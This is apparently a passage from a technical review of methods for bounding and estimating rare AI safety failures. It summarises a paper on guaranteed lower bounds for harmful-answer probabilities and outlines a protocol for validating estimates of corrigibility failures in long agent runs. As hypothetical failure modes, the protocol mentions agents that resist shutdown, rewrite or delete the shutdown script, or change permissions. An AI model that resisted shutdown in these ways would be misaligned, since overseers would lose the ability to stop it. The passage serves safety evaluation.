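*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed lower limit, rather than an estimate, for the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The possible answers form a tree in which each step adds a token, and the probability of a branch is the product of its token probabilities. If a search finds harmful branches that do not overlap, the sum of their probabilities cannot exceed the true rate, however poor the search was. A longer search can raise this limit but never lower it.

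The program first searches branches that are fairly likely and whose activations point in a harmful direction. It computes this direction from 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers. If the direction is wrong, the search finds less, but the limit still holds. The guarantee depends on three conditions. The program must have the exact token probabilities under the decoding settings in question. The judge's verdict must define what counts as harmful. Once an answer becomes harmful, it must stay harmful whatever follows, so the program can count a branch without exploring the rest of it.

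Only the lower limit is certain in this sense. The upper limit comes from the ordinary exact interval for a direct count and holds with 95% confidence. The table gives both limits for four requests at temperature 1, where sampling kept only the ten most likely tokens. Each limit used about 1,000 generated tokens.

| Model and subject of the request | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, chemical ingredients | 2.3 in 100 trillion | 26% |
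| Llama-3.2-3B, explosives | 4.3 in 10 million | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Wi-Fi hacking | 7.9 in 10 billion | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, bank robbery | 1.8 in 100 million | 10.2% |

In the best case, the two limits differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a few dozen complete answers in most of these settings, and only about a dozen for Phi-4. More samples would lower the upper limits at the usual rate for direct counting.

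The lower limits are also a poor way to compare models or settings. For the request about bank robbery, the limit was 74 times higher at temperature 0.4 than at 1. A low temperature concentrates the probability on fewer branches, so a short search can cover more of it. The limit can therefore be higher at a low temperature even if the model is no more dangerous.

Long agent runs satisfy the third condition, because nothing that happens after a failure can remove it from the run. But if the agent's tokens have an average surprisal of 0.1 nats, a particular run of 50,000 tokens has a probability of only about exp(−5,000), and no search could find enough such runs for their probabilities to add up to 1 in 5,000. Searching only the last 400 tokens after a fixed prefix would help, since a typical branch would then have a probability of about 4 in 10¹⁸. The resulting lower bound would still be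 tiny, would apply only to that prefix, and would require an environment whose responses have known probabilities. For agents, the method of Nazeri and colleagues is therefore closer to red-teaming than to estimation. It can prove that a failure is possible and give a lower bound on its probability, but that bound may be far below the real rate.

### A validation protocol for long runs

No published work has fully checked an estimator for rare corrigibility failures on long agent runs, but the evidence so far suggests how a developer could do this.

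Before seeing any results, evaluators should write down the failure definition, the tasks, the decoding settings and the judge's rule, along with the estimator's settings, such as the stages for splitting or the warning sign for restarts. Settling borderline cases afterwards can change the rate by a factor of three, as with DeepSeek, and evaluators may move it towards the estimate without noticing.

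The next step is to try the estimator where direct counts are possible. The developer could keep the agent and the script but make the failure more common, for instance by leaving out the instruction to accept shutdown or by blocking the official route to finishing the task. They could then compare the estimate with a direct count at failure rates of about 1 in 50 and 1 in 500. If the error is larger at the lower rate, it will probably be larger still at 1 in 5,000. Planted failures can test the estimator at the real failure rate. Each comparison needs repeated estimates, since one good result may be luck. Even 20 repetitions give only a rough idea of the worst cases, because the 95th percentile depends on just one or two of them.

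Repeating one method doesn't reveal its bias. In GA-AMLS, five runs on the same tokens gave similar results even where they were far from the true rate. A better check is to compare methods that depend on different assumptions. Splitting depends on the stages, reweighting on the proposal's coverage, and extrapolation on the shape of the trend. If the estimates disagree, at least one assumption is wrong, as in ALE's encryption example, where two estimates differed a hundredfold.

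Agreement is harder to interpret, because the methods may miss the same failures. Suppose the developer steers the agent towards deliberate resistance, and also uses splitting with a written plan as one of the stages. Neither method is likely to find runs in which the agent accidentally deletes the script while clearing out old files. If such accidents made up half of all failures, both estimates could be close to half the true rate. The methods would also normally share the same judge, sandbox and tasks, so their agreement can't show that any of these is right. It also can't show that the rate will be the same in deployment.

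The developer should read the failures and sort them by route and apparent cause. If a trained proposal produces only rewritten scripts, while the target model's few known failures include changed permissions, the estimate is incomplete however narrow its error bars are. Finding the same routes in both sets is weaker evidence that the estimate is complete. If the target model has produced three failures and the proposal covers the routes of all three, other routes could still account for up to 63% of the target's failures, at 95% confidence. With 20 such failures the figure falls to 14%, but at a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 runs, collecting 20 takes about 100,000 runs.

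Finally, the developer should state a prediction and test it with new direct runs. Suppose the methods all give a failure rate of 1 in 5,000. The developer should then expect three failures in 15,000 new runs, and could decide beforehand to reject the estimate if there are seven or more. A correct estimate would be rejected only about 3% of the time. If the true rate were five times higher than estimated, the test would reject the estimate 99% of the time, but if it were twice as high, only 39% of the time. Zero failures would be some evidence that the true rate is lower than estimated, since this result has a 5% chance if the estimate is correct.

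These runs would take 750 million tokens, far fewer than the 25 billion needed to measure the rate to within 10%. They are a fair test only if the developer has not used them to tune the estimator. A developer who adjusts the estimator after seeing the count will need another set of runs to test the new version.
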